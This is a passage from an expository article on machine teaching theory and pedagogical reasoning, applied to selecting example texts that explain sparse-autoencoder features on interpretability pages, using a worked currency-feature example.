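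Goldman and H. David Mathias later proposed a weaker rule, which most researchers on teaching have adopted. The teacher must label every example truthfully, and a reader who has reached the right answer must not change it when shown more true examples. The numbering code breaks this rule because it uses "twenty dollars" to stand for R1 and "the cat slept" for R5. Both readings fit both snippets, so a reader shown both would have to give up one reading, even when it is the right one.

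Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked how few examples a teacher needs under this rule. They say two readings clash when each fits the examples chosen for the other, and they prove that a teacher and reader can satisfy the rule exactly when the teacher's choices produce no clashes. The non-clashing teaching dimension is therefore the smallest number of examples the rule allows.

For the currency list, this number is 1. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, prove that one example per reading is enough for any list of up to five readings. This table gives one possible choice beside the sets for the other two kinds of teaching:

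| Reading | Ordinary teaching set | Recursive | Non-clashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: only "dollars" | B silent | B silent | B silent |
| R2: currency units | B fires, C silent, D silent | C silent, D silent | C silent |
| R3: any unit after a number | C fires, D silent | C fires, D silent | D silent |
| R4: money and finance | C silent, D fires | C silent, D fires | D fires |
| R5: quantities or finance | C fires, D fires | C fires, D fires | C fires |

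For example, R4 fits the snippet chosen for R2, since the feature doesn't fire on "six kilograms" under either reading. But R2 doesn't fit the snippet chosen for R4, so the two readings don't clash.

The last column obeys the rule against collusion but still looks a lot like a code. Without the table, a reader who learns only that a feature does not fire on "six kilograms" will not conclude that it fires on currency units. Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general definition of collusion. Non-clashing teaching is best taken as a limit on what conventions can achieve. The conventions worth using for features are ones that readers already follow or that a prompt can state in a sentence.

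### Teaching compared with random examples

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the best-known measure of how hard it is to learn from random examples. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the readings on a list can label in every possible way. The currency list has a VC dimension of 2, because R2 to R5 give "six kilograms" and "the bank closed" all four combinations of labels, and the list has fewer than the eight readings needed to label three inputs in every way.

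The ordinary teaching dimension can be far above or far below the VC dimension. The list of currencies with one possible exception has a VC dimension of 1, because no reading has two exceptions, yet its teaching dimension is as high as possible. Choosing the examples carefully doesn't help there because each one rules out so little. Goldman and Kearns also build lists where every reading has one input that identifies it, but the VC dimension is as large as the length of the list allows.

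The recursive dimension follows the VC dimension more closely. Mansouri and Zilles report that it can be 5/3 times the VC dimension, but is never more than about 39 times the square of the VC dimension. This upper bound is very loose, since it allows about 150 examples when the VC dimension is 2. In 2025 Simon listed as an open question whether the recursive dimension is always at most some fixed multiple of the VC dimension.

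Researchers have also conjectured that the non-clashing dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, and Khazaliya and Kuske still described this as open in October 2026. Liu and Li (2026) announced a proof in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, but one step requires that in any list of readings with VC dimension 2, some pair of examples fits only one reading. That step fails for a list of ten readings found by Manfred Warmuth. The list has VC dimension 2, but Doliwa and colleagues confirm that every reading in it needs at least three examples to rule out the others.

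### The list of readings

All these numbers depend on which readings are on the list. Zhu and colleagues note that the classical theory assumes the teacher knows the learner's full set of hypotheses. If R4 were not on the currency list, "forty yen" and "six kilograms" would be enough to teach R2. If "currency units except the euro" were added to the list, no selection from the five snippets would be enough, because this reading agrees with R2 on all of them. The pool would need a text that mentions euros.

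Adding a reading to the list can never make the ordinary teaching set for R2 smaller. If the list is incomplete, a reader who considers every listed reading and some others therefore needs at least as many examples as the list requires. That number may be too high for a reader who would never consider some of the listed readings, because the teacher would include examples to prevent mistakes this reader would not make.

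The list matters less if the teacher can ignore small errors. Goldman and Kearns suggest a version of teaching in which the examples only have to rule out readings that are not close to the true one. If euros are rare in the texts that matter, the teacher then doesn't have to rule out "currency units except the euro". But the teacher still has to think of the readings that are badly wrong.

Nobody can list every reading that a person or a language model might form from a page of text. A set of examples that rules out every other reading on the teacher's list may still fit one the teacher never thought of, and the reader may choose that one.

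## How readers interpret examples they know were chosen

In the classical theory, readers use an example only to rule out the interpretations it contradicts. Real readers also prefer some of the remaining interpretations to others, partly because of what they believe about how the examples were chosen. Someone who sees three snippets about dollars may think that if the feature fired on other currencies, one of them would probably have appeared. Whether that is a good inference depends on who or what picked the snippets.

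### Random texts, random firing texts and helpful choices

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, compare three assumptions a learner can make about how examples were chosen. Under weak sampling, somebody picks items at random from everything available and then labels them. A speaker with the concept "cat" in mind might pick a desk and say that it isn't a cat. Under strong sampling, somebody picks at random from the items that belong to the concept, so the speaker would point to one of the cats in the room. Under pedagogical sampling, a teacher picks the items that will help the learner most.

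With weak sampling, the choice of items doesn't depend on the concept, so readers learn only from the labels. In the currency example, three "dollars" snippets labelled "fires" fit all five readings, so a reader who started by giving each reading a 20% probability would still give each one 20%.

Strong sampling favours narrow readings. Suppose snippets about dollars, yen, kilograms and banks are equally common in the pool. If the feature fires only on the word "dollars" (R1), three random draws from its firing texts will all be about dollars. If it fires on currency units (R2), half of its firing texts are about dollars, so the chance of drawing three dollar snippets is (1/2)³, or 1/8. The chance is 1/27 for R3 (any unit after a number) and for R4 (money and finance), and 1/64 for R5 (quantities or finance). With equal priors, the reader should now give R1 a probability of 82% and R2 only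 10%, although the snippets and their labels have not changed.

Children make similar inferences when they learn words. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) describes an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which a teacher gave a new name to three identical objects. Children tended to use the name only for objects exactly like those three. Children who had picked the three objects themselves treated the similarity as a coincidence and used the name more widely.

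A helpful teacher chooses examples rather than drawing them at random. *Showing versus Doing* (2016), by Ho, Littman and colleagues, gives the example of teaching "even numbers" with three numbers, where repeats are allowed. Random draws are as likely to produce 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but only a poor teacher would choose the first set, because a beginner would conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

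### A model of the teacher and the reader

Shafto and colleagues describe pedagogical sampling with two equations. With D for a set of labelled examples and R for a reading, they are:

P_teacher(D | R) ∝ P_reader(R | D)^α

P_reader(R | D) = P_teacher(D | R)·P(R) / Σ P_teacher(D | R′)·P(R′)

The first equation gives the probability that a teacher of R will show D. The more strongly D would make the reader believe R, the more likely the teacher is to choose it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities of all the truthfully labelled sets must add up to 1. The second equation is Bayes' rule, where P(R) is the reader's belief in R before seeing any examples and the sum runs over every reading R′ under consideration.

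The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher prefers examples that help the reader. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random from the truthful sets. At α = 1, the teacher picks each set in proportion to how sure it would make the reader, so a set that would make the reader 80% sure is twice as likely as one that would make the reader 40% sure. As α goes to infinity, the teacher shows only the sets that produce the strongest belief. That would be ideal for a teacher who knew exactly which readings the reader considers and how plausible each one seems. Shafto and colleagues regard a weaker preference as safer for a teacher who may be wrong about this, and use α = 1 throughout.

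The two equations are circular, because the teacher's choice depends on the reader's beliefs and the reader's beliefs depend on the teacher's choice. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random and work out what a reader would believe after each possible set. Then we work out which sets a helpful teacher would show that reader, what a reader who expects this teacher would believe, and so on until the numbers stop changing, which is called a fixed point. There can be more than one fixed point, and the starting assumption determines which one the calculation reaches. Shafto and colleagues start from weak sampling if the teacher can show negative examples and from strong sampling otherwise. They claim only that the equations describe where sensible reasoning would end up, not that people go through these rounds in their heads.

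### The currency feature again

Suppose a teacher may show any two of the five snippets and chooses "six kilograms" and "the bank closed", both labelled "silent". These rule out R3, R4 and R5. A literal reader, who treats the examples as if nobody had chosen them to help, is left with R1 and R2 and gives each a probability of 50%.

A pedagogical reader also considers which pair of snippets the teacher would have chosen under each rule. The five snippets make ten pairs. If R1 were true, any of the four pairs that include "forty yen" would have identified it with certainty, because R1 is the only rule under which the feature is silent there. A teacher of R1 with α = 1 would therefore choose the kilograms and the bank only 8% of the time. No pair identifies R2 with certainty, and this pair is one of the three best, so a teacher of R2 would choose it 14% of the time. The reader's belief in R2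 should be 14/(14 + 8), or about 63%.

The reader's belief in R2 depends on α and on how many rounds of reasoning the two sides go through. After one round, it is 50% if α is 0, 78% if α is 2, and close to 100% if α is very large. If α stays at 1, a second round raises the belief to 69%, and further rounds bring it to a fixed point of 83%. The pedagogical reader thus moves, without any prior agreement, towards the conclusion that recursive teaching reaches by convention.

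This saves the teacher one example, since the ordinary teaching set for R2 also includes "forty yen". But a reader who doesn't expect the teacher to choose helpful examples still has no reason to prefer R2 to R1.

### Rectangles and lines

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a game. A teacher knows where a rectangle lies on a board and labels points as inside or outside it, and a learner has to draw the rectangle from those points. This is the two-property version of the boxes from the theory, where two points in opposite corners are enough for a learner who prefers the smallest box. The model predicts that teachers will mark opposite corners and learners will draw the smallest box without agreeing to do so, because each side expects this of the other.

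Eighteen students taught first and then learned. Another 26 only learned, from points they believed a teacher had picked. The remaining 29 learned without a teacher's choices.

The teaching group behaved much as the model predicts. Per unit of area, .87 of the points they placed inside the rectangles were in the corners. The band nearest the edge held .97 of the points they placed outside. These outside points correspond to close silent examples, and the students used them without being told to.

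When both points were inside, learners in the first two groups drew rectangles with the points near the corners. The third group showed no such tendency. However, these learners had chosen their own two points and then found out whether each was inside, so they differed from the other groups in where the points lay as well as in what they believed about the points.

The two groups with a teacher differed when one point was inside the rectangle and the other outside. Students who had already taught drew rectangles with the inside point near a corner. Those who had not taught did the opposite, like the students without a teacher. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples they used and don't have to work out a teacher's reasoning from scratch. A feature page that mixes texts where the feature fires with texts where it doesn't is more like these mixed pairs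 than like the pairs of inside points, so its makers shouldn't expect a newcomer to see why each text was chosen.

A second experiment more clearly separates the effect of the examples from the effect of beliefs about them. It used a category of 27 lines of different lengths, most close to the average. When 28 students were asked to pick three lines to teach somebody how the lengths vary, nearly half chose a short one, a medium one and a long one. Random draws would usually have given three medium lines.

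Another 84 people then learned from three lines and rated how likely nine new lines were to belong to the category. Some saw lines that a teacher had picked, and others saw lines drawn at random. In each group, the experimenters told some people that a teacher had chosen the lines and the rest that the lines were random.

People who believed that a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths, whether the lines they saw were a teacher's or random. The range was narrowest among people who saw random lines but thought a teacher had chosen them, and widest among people who saw a teacher's lines but thought they were random. So readers who are told the wrong thing about how examples were chosen can judge a category to be too narrow or too broad.

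### How people choose examples

Teachers don't always choose examples close to the boundary. Shafto and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Avrahami and others, in which people taught categories of semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Neighbouring figures were hard to tell apart, and the teachers mostly chose positive examples and stayed away from the boundary. The model reproduces this pattern if it assumes that learners sometimes misperceive a figure, since they could easily assign a borderline one to the wrong category. Similarly, a silent text that closely resembles the firing texts is useful only if the reader can see how it differs from them.

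Rules about text are more like network features. For *Pedagogical learning* (2017), Ouyang and Frank asked people to teach four rules by making up strings of characters as examples. The rules covered strings of exactly five digits, strings that end in "s", strings in square brackets, and strings of three or more a's. The 39 people whose data Ouyang and Frank kept gave between 1 and 13 examples for each rule, with nearly equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

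Many negative examples were near misses. People often wrote a string that followed the rule and then changed it slightly so that it broke the rule, as in 12345 followed by 1234. Such pairs did not appear in the rectangle game, where the outside points were near the edge but not near the inside points. The examples also came in groups of similar strings, and the first string was positive in 102 groups and negative in 28.

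Ouyang and Frank showed each set to ten other people, who had to guess the rule. Success varied a good deal, partly because some teachers had given only one example. Some learners also guessed rules that the teachers had probably never considered. A few thought that the five digits had to be in increasing order. When the rule was "three or more a's", others guessed that it allowed any string of one repeated letter. Both guesses are natural if the examples are 12345 and aaa. A teacher who had thought of them could have ruled them out by adding 58432 as a positive example and bbb as a negative one.

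The teachers mislabelled 6.6% of their strings. Ouyang and Frank suspect that such errors are especially harmful to learners who expect help, because they will look for a reason behind every example. A snippet could do the same harm if shortening it made its label wrong. Ouyang and Frank also expect teaching to look different when people must select existing examples instead of writing new ones, as they usually must with a pool of real texts.

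A teacher choosing positive examples also has to decide between typical cases and varied ones. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to teach invented species of aliens. The members of each species varied gradually from one extreme form to another, and participants could pick one, two or three of them as examples. When they could pick only one, they most often chose the midpoint (26% of trials), followed by the two extremes (12.5% each). The most common pair was the two extremes, and the most common trio added the midpoint.

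The researchers compared these choices with four strategies, using an image network to measure how similar the aliens looked. The first strategy picks the most typical members, the second picks a set in which every member of the species has a close match, the third picks the members that differ most from one another, and the fourth combines the second and third. When people could pick two or three members, the first strategy matched their choices worst. The second and fourth matched much better. If a feature's strongest texts are all alike, a page that shows only those texts most resembles the first strategy. The study did not test which sets help a learner most.

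Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this on a different kind of problem in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*. Each of 151 teachers made strings of ten coloured beads that had to contain three short patterns for a learner to discover. The researchers fitted α separately for each teacher. The pedagogical model predicted the strings better than a random choice among all valid strings, largely because people preferred simple strings that fit few other sets of patterns.

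Another 295 people then tried to recover the patterns without knowing where each string came from. They recovered more patterns from strings chosen by the pedagogical model than from random strings, and the most from strings made by people. The average was still only about one pattern in three. When the learners had to make new strings, the model's choices helped no more than random strings did, but the strings made by people still helped.

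The model did not account for how human teachers tended to lay the patterns out one after another from left to right. Adding this tendency improved its predictions. A program that picks examples for an idealised reader can leave out such habits, so it makes sense to test its choices on the readers who will use them.

### What readers conclude from what is missing

A reader who trusts a teacher also learns from what the teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) showed a drawback of this in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*. They gave 85 preschool children a toy with four hidden functions: a tube that squeaked, a light, a pad that played music, and a mirror. Before the children played with it, an experimenter introduced the toy in one of four ways. For one group, she said she would show how the toy worked and made it squeak. For a second group, she did the same but broke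 off immediately afterwards, saying she had forgotten something. For a third, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and for a fourth, she showed no function at all.

The children who had received the complete lesson found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions, compared with averages between 1.15 and 1.3 in the other groups. The children who had the complete lesson also tried fewer kinds of action and spent more of their time on the squeaker.

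In the model, when someone tries parts of a toy at random, finding a squeak in one part gives a learner no evidence about the others. But a helpful teacher who knew of four functions would have shown all four, so a learner who is shown only one can reasonably take that as evidence that there are no others. An interruption weakens this inference, because the teacher might have gone on to show more.

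Whom the teacher is addressing also matters. In a second experiment, with 64 children, some only overheard the lesson. Those who heard the teacher talking to another child explored about as little as children taught directly, while those who heard her talking to an adult explored more. Bonawitz and colleagues think the children assumed that another child, but not an adult, knew roughly what they knew, although the researchers can't rule out that the children paid less attention when the lesson was for an adult.

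The first experiment resembles the case of a feature with several unrelated senses, such as the GPT-2 XL neuron that has at least three. If a page shows examples of only two senses and presents them as a lesson, the reader has good reason to think there isn't a third.

A lesson does not always discourage exploration. Zsoldos and Király gave 148 children a similar toy, and let some of them find a function themselves before an adult said "This is how this toy can be played with!" These children went on to try 5.75 kinds of action on average, compared with 4.44 for children who had watched the adult demonstrate the function and roughly 6 for the groups without a lesson. They also found more further functions than the children who had watched, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Readers could follow a similar order on Neuronpedia by testing a few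 ideas in its box for trying out texts before they see the chosen examples. It is unknown whether this works as well for features as for toys.

### Wrong guesses about the teacher

Readers who take a helpful teacher's examples literally miss some of the information in the teacher's choices. They can also make the opposite mistake, assuming that examples were chosen to be helpful when they weren't, and infer information that isn't there. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that the second mistake is at least as bad as the first on any task.

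They treat teaching as a game in which both sides receive the same payoff, such as the accuracy of the learner's conclusion. The proof compares four pairings in three steps:

- With a helpful teacher, a pedagogical learner does at least as well as a literal one, because the pedagogical learner's strategy is by definition the best response to that teacher.
- With a literal learner, a helpful teacher does at least as well as an unhelpful one, because the helpful teacher chooses examples with the literal learner in mind.
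- With an unhelpful teacher, a literal learner does at least as well as a pedagogical one, because the literal learner's strategy is the best response to that teacher.

A helpful teacher with a literal learner therefore ranks second among the four pairings, and an unhelpful teacher with a pedagogical learner ranks last. In the currency example, suppose a computer picked the kilograms and the bank at random. R1 and R2 would be equally likely, but the pedagogical reader would choose R2 with 63% confidence. The reader would be right only half the time and would be too confident.

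The proof assumes that the learner's model of the teacher is exactly right. To see what happens with real teachers, Milli and Dragan used data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people, who moved across a grid of coloured tiles. The participants knew which of three colours were safe, and a program had to work this out from their routes. Some participants only had to reach a goal. Others knew that a learner would see their route, and they often made detours across several safe colours or went round in loops.

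A literal program inferred the safe colours more accurately than a pedagogical one from the routes of people who were not teaching. The pedagogical program should have been more accurate with people who were trying to teach, but it was again slightly less accurate, though not significantly so. Its model of a teacher fitted only 70.0% of these people better than a model of somebody just heading for the goal did. In simulations, this mixture of behaviours reduced the pedagogical program's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal program. The pedagogical program should still have been more accurate, so the real teachers must have departed from its model in other ways too.

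Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting which examples people choose but worse at inferring from those examples what the people meant. Giving the pedagogical program a more predictive model of teachers did not improve its conclusions.

Ouyang and Frank had found an advantage for a pedagogical program on their string rules. For each set of examples, their programs had to choose between the true rule and two similar ones. In the best case, the literal program gave the true rule a probability of 0.25 and the pedagogical program gave it 0.8. The pedagogical program was never clearly worse, but it had no advantage at α = 1, the value in the original model. It could also compare the teacher's choice with sets that real people had made for all three rules. Such a short list of candidates and such comparison sets would be hard to obtain for network features.

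The two results are compatible if pedagogical reading helps only when the reader has a good idea of how the teacher behaves. Sporring also concludes, in a review of how people correct the output of image-segmentation programs (*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, 2026), that a mismatch between the assumed and the actual teaching can eliminate the benefit.

### What a feature page should tell its reader

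Many feature pages show the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, and this selection fits none of the three sampling assumptions. The texts are not drawn at random from all those on which the feature fires, and nobody chose them to distinguish one interpretation from another. If the strongest texts are all about dollars, a reader learns little more from three of them than from one.

This table shows how much a reader with equal priors should believe R1 and R2 after seeing three "dollars" snippets that fire:

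| How the reader thinks someone picked the snippets | R1: only "dollars" | R2: currency units (true) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all texts, with labels added afterwards | 20% | 20% |
| The three strongest firing texts | 41% | 21% |
| At random from the firing texts | 82% | 10% |
| By a teacher who wants to help (α = 1, one round) | 97% | 2% |

The second row assumes that each kind of text on which the feature fires is equally likely to activate it most strongly, and that the kind that does fills the top three places. The last row assumes that the teacher could have shown any three texts on which the feature fires, and starts from strong sampling. A reader who mistakes a list of the strongest texts for examples chosen to teach will be almost certain of the wrong answer, even though every label on the page is correct. One sentence explaining how the texts were selected would prevent this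 mistake.

A page that shows examples of where a feature fires should state how they were chosen, for example "the ten highest activations in 10 million tokens" or "ten random texts from all those where the feature fires". With a heading such as "examples of this feature", readers have to guess the procedure, and the experiments with lines suggest that their guess affects how widely they generalise. If a page combines several procedures, each group of texts needs its own description.

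If the feature is silent on half the texts on a page, a reader who takes the page for a random sample will conclude that the feature fires about half the time. The page should therefore give the share of texts in the pool on which the feature fires. If somebody picked the silent texts because they resemble firing ones, the page should also say that, so readers know to look for a small difference.

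The page should present its examples as a lesson only if somebody chose them to rule out other readings, and it should state what the lesson covers. A note such as "These texts show the three senses we found, and there may be others" gives readers a reason to keep looking, much as the interruption gave the children a reason to keep exploring the toy.

The readers in these experiments were people or Bayesian programs. A language model acting as explainer may respond differently to a note about how the texts were chosen, but adding one to the prompt takes almost no effort.

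The theorem implies that a helpful teacher with a literal reader is the safer mismatch, so it is sensible to choose examples that would convince a literal reader and treat any further inference as a bonus. For the currency feature, that means including "forty yen" with the kilograms and bank examples, even though a pedagogical reader might not need it.

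## Searching a pool of real texts for a good set

The currency example came with five snippets, five readings and a table of what each reading predicts. A real feature comes with none of these. The teacher has a network and a large pool of texts, and must produce the rest before choosing any examples. This takes five steps:

1. Run the pool through the network, record the feature's activations, and draw a shortlist of a few hundred texts, each labelled as firing or silent.
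2. Collect rival readings of the feature.
3. Give a judge one reading at a time and have it mark the texts on which the feature should fire if that reading is right.
4. Give every reading a starting weight, and pick the text that takes the most weight away from wrong readings.
5. Reduce the weights to match and pick again, until the best reading holds a chosen share of the total or the page is full.

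No published study appears to have chosen examples for a network feature in this way. The last two steps come from research on teaching people and programs to classify things, and the guarantees proved in that research apply to network features only if its assumptions do too.

### Collecting rival readings

Rival readings can come from the readers themselves. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) wanted to teach online workers to tell butterflies from moths. They had 60 workers label 160 images, inferred the rule behind each worker's answers, and used 15 of these rules as the list of rival readings. For a task about woodpeckers, they instead wrote out every rule that used at most two of 13 visible properties, such as a red crown. Adding the correct rule brought this list to 339.

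A teacher of features can use both methods. Instead of asking workers, the teacher can have several language models write descriptions from different samples of firing texts. Han and colleagues complain that different models often explain the same feature differently. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single description, but it helps the teacher because each disagreement points to a mistake that the examples may need to prevent.

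Deliberately varying each description is the equivalent of writing out the rules. Dropping a condition from "currency units" gives "any unit after a number", and adding one gives "only dollars". These variants matter because the models may all have seen similar texts and made the same mistake.

Pairing each interpretation based on meaning with one based on vocabulary is also useful. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature that is better interpreted as responding to technical and geometric words than as detecting reasoning. The texts it fires on most strongly show a model working through an equation or planning an answer, which suggests reasoning, but it also fires strongly on a sentence about a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle.

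If a feature may have several senses, the list of readings needs to include combinations of them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) clusters the image patches that most activate a neuron and proposes a concept for each cluster. This list would contain only single senses, so the teacher would have to add readings such as "the first sense or the second".

The starting weights should reflect how plausible each reading will seem to the reader. Equal weights are the simplest choice, but they don't work when the list of readings is unlimited. Hernández-Orallo and Telle (2018), in *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes*, give simpler rules more weight. They suggest that most people, told that "dollars", "euros" and "yens" belong to a category and "deutschemarks" does not, will conclude that it contains currencies that are legal tender today. Endless other rules fit those four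 words, but most are more complicated. The teacher and the reader have to agree on what is simple, just as they have to agree on a preference order in recursive teaching.

Hernández-Orallo and Telle also show how to allow for readings that nobody has listed. In one case, they name six readings and leave 18% of the starting weight for all the others. The reading they want to teach starts at 5%, rises to just over half after two examples, and reaches 71% after a third, with unlisted readings holding the remaining 29%. These figures depend on an assumption about how many unlisted readings each example rules out, and a teacher of features would have to guess this too.

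### Marking the shortlist

With 20 readings and 500 texts, the judge has to make 10,000 decisions. That is manageable for one feature but hard to scale to a million features, so the shortlist should contain texts on which the readings are likely to differ. It needs firing texts from the whole range of activations and silent texts that resemble them. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for silent sentences similar to firing ones and use them to disprove finished descriptions. Such sentences are also good candidates for a teaching set.

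The judge's answers can be more informative than a plain yes or no. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has a judge model answer "yes" or "no" for each text and records the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A teacher can use these numbers to tell whether a reading firmly predicts firing on a text or leaves it uncertain.

If two readings have the same marks on every shortlisted text, the teacher can search the rest of the pool for a text where they differ, or write one and run it through the network. If neither works, it may not matter which of the two the reader adopts.

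### When no reading fits

The marks also show how often each reading disagrees with the network. The teacher should check this before choosing examples, because the weights are only relative. A reading that is wrong on a third of the texts can still end up with 97% of the weight if the other readings are wrong more often.

If every reading makes many mistakes, the teacher should first check whether the judge applied the readings correctly. Then the teacher can collect the texts that the best reading gets wrong and ask a language model what they have in common. The model may find a missing sense, which the teacher can add to the reading with "or", or an exception, which the teacher can add with "except". The judge then marks the shortlist again for the new readings.

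If there is still no exact fit, the teacher can treat the reading with the fewest errors as the target. Singla and colleagues did this in all three of their tasks and removed the images that the target rule misclassified, so that their guarantee would apply. A teacher of features should also keep texts that the target reading gets wrong out of the teaching set, because they would push the reader away from it. But the page should state how common these texts are, for example "this rule is wrong about 8% of the firing texts in our sample", so that the reader doesn't think the rule is more reliable than it is.

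### Readers who do not give up a reading at once

The classical theory assumes that a reader abandons a reading for good after one contradiction. Singla and colleagues assume a less perfect learner, which holds one rule at a time until an example contradicts it. It then picks a rule at random, favouring those that have agreed better with the examples so far, but it may still pick one that an example has contradicted. The learner does not know that anyone is teaching it, so it is a literal reader.

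In a simplified version of this model, every contradiction multiplies a reading's weight by the same number q:

Q(R | D) = P(R) · q^(number of examples in D that contradict R)

P(R) is the starting weight of R, and the reader's belief in R is Q(R | D) divided by the sum of Q(R′ | D) over all readings R′. If q = 0, this is the classical reader.

In the full model, a reading loses more weight the more firmly it predicted the wrong label. If the model's sensitivity is set to 1 and firmness is measured by the judge's log odds, the reading's weight is multiplied by the probability that the judge gave to the correct label. For example, if the judge was 90% sure that the feature would fire on "six kilograms" under R3 (any unit after a number), and the feature does not fire there, R3's weight falls to a tenth of what it was.

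Suppose that q is 0.1 for every contradiction in the currency example, and that the five readings start with equal weights. The pool now has many snippets of each of the five kinds, in equal numbers. The method of Singla and colleagues then chooses these examples:

| Example added | Belief in R2 (currency units) |
|---|---|
| none | 20% |
| "six kilograms", silent | 31% |
| "the bank closed", silent | 45% |
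| "forty yen", fires | 76% |
| another quantity, silent | 83% |
| another text about finance, silent | 89% |
| another currency, fires | 97% |

The first three examples form the smallest teaching set, which would make a classical reader certain of R2. This reader gives R2 a probability of only 76% after seeing them, because R1, R3 and R4 each keep a tenth of their weight and R5 keeps a hundredth. A second example of each kind raises R2 to 97%. A page for this reader therefore needs some repetition, but the repeats should be different texts that rule out the same readings.

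### What the greedy method guarantees

A text can raise belief in the right reading by more when other texts are already on the page. "Forty yen" would raise belief in R2 by only 4 percentage points if it came first, but it adds 31 when it comes third. This makes it hard to prove anything about the natural method of adding whichever text raises belief most at each step, because a text that adds little at first may be essential later.

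Singla and colleagues therefore use a different score:

F(D) = Σ (P(R) − Q(R | D)) · err(R)

The sum runs over all readings, and err(R) is the share of texts that R gets wrong. So F is the weight that the examples have removed from wrong readings, with readings that make more mistakes counting for more. The network's labels determine both Q and err.

F has diminishing returns, meaning that a text never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. With q = 0.1, a contradiction removes nine tenths of whatever weight a reading still has, so it removes less if earlier examples have already reduced that weight. "The bank closed" adds 0.108 to F at the start but 0.043 after "six kilograms", because both contradict R5. "Forty yen" adds 0.036 in both cases.

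Diminishing returns make the greedy method reliable. Suppose adding the best set of k texts would raise the current score by some amount. The gains from adding each of those texts on its own sum to at least that amount, so at least one text adds a k-th of it or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much, so each step closes at least a k-th of the remaining gap to the best set's score.

From this, Singla and colleagues prove that their method brings the reader's average error down to ε or less after at most

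OPT(p·ε/2) · log(1/(p·ε))

examples. Here p is the starting weight of the right reading, and OPT(x) is the smallest number of examples with which any method could reach an error of x. The method can tell when to stop without knowing OPT. It stops when the remaining weight of the wrong readings, multiplied by their error rates, adds up to no more than p·ε.

The limit is loose. For an error of 1% in the currency example, it allows about 56 examples, but the greedy method stops after the six in the table, and no set of five would be enough. A low starting weight for the right reading raises the limit, which is a reason not to fill the list with far-fetched rival readings.

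The proof assumes that one listed reading fits every text in the pool and that all the labels are correct. The teacher must also know the reader's list, the starting weights and how the reader responds to contradictions. The error rate applies to the shortlist, not to ordinary text.

Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, study a related greedy method for a teacher who can teach whichever reading is easiest. They construct lists of rectangles for which a few examples would be enough, but the greedy method, adding one example at a time, needs a number that grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Adding examples in pairs slows this growth without stopping it. The result does not carry over directly to a teacher of features, because that teacher has a fixed target.

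### Deciding how many examples to show

Going from 76% to 97% takes three more examples. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work each one causes, which is the trade-off in the earlier formula Risk(R) + η·Cost(D). Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, gives a version for a reader who holds degrees of belief:

−log(belief in the right reading after D) + effort(D)

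The first term is zero when the reader is certain of the right reading and grows as belief in it falls. The simplest measure of effort is a fixed penalty c per example. In the currency example, with natural logarithms, the best number of examples is six if c is 0.05 and three if c is 0.1. If c is above about 0.45, the teacher should show nothing, because no set improves the reader's belief enough to outweigh its penalty. Zhu also found a case where not teaching was best.

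The teaching dimension is a special case of this objective. The best set is a smallest teaching set if the reader starts with equal belief in every reading and drops any reading that an example contradicts, and if the penalty per example is at most one divided by the number of readings.

Effort can also depend on which examples the teacher chooses. Zhu considers teaching a threshold between 0 and 1 to a learner who has trouble telling similar items apart. If the effort is c divided by the distance between the two examples, the best pair is exactly c apart, even though a closer pair would locate the threshold more precisely. A teacher of features could likewise assign more effort to a long text, or to a text that doesn't make the feature fire but is hard to tell apart from one that does.

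Effort is often hard to quantify, and Zhu and colleagues describe two alternatives that avoid this problem. The teacher can fix the acceptable error and look for the set that achieves it with the least effort, or limit the effort and look for the set with the lowest error. These correspond to the procedure's two stopping rules, which are to stop when belief reaches a target or when the page is full.

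### Searching among whole sets

The greedy method never compares whole sets. There are about 2 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten texts from 500, so the teacher cannot score them all, but it can draw sets at random, with better sets more likely to be drawn. *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) does this by drawing each set with the probability that the helpful teacher in the Bayesian model would give it when α = 1.

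For a feature, the method would start with any ten texts and swap one of them for another. If the new set teaches better, the teacher keeps it. If it teaches half as well, the teacher keeps it with a probability of one half, and so on for other ratios. Over many swaps, the search visits each set roughly in proportion to its probability. Because it sometimes accepts a worse set, it can move away from a selection that no single swap would improve.

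Eaves and Shafto also could not score even one set exactly, because it took too much computation. Their learner was a topic model, a program that works out which groups of words tend to occur together. Scoring two five-word documents under three topics requires considering 59,049 ways of assigning the words to topics, and longer documents soon make exact scoring impossible. Eaves and Shafto therefore estimated each score from a random sample of the assignments. The search remains valid if the estimates are right on average, apart from a constant factor. A teacher with a list of 20 readings can skip the estimation, because exact scores are easy to calculate.

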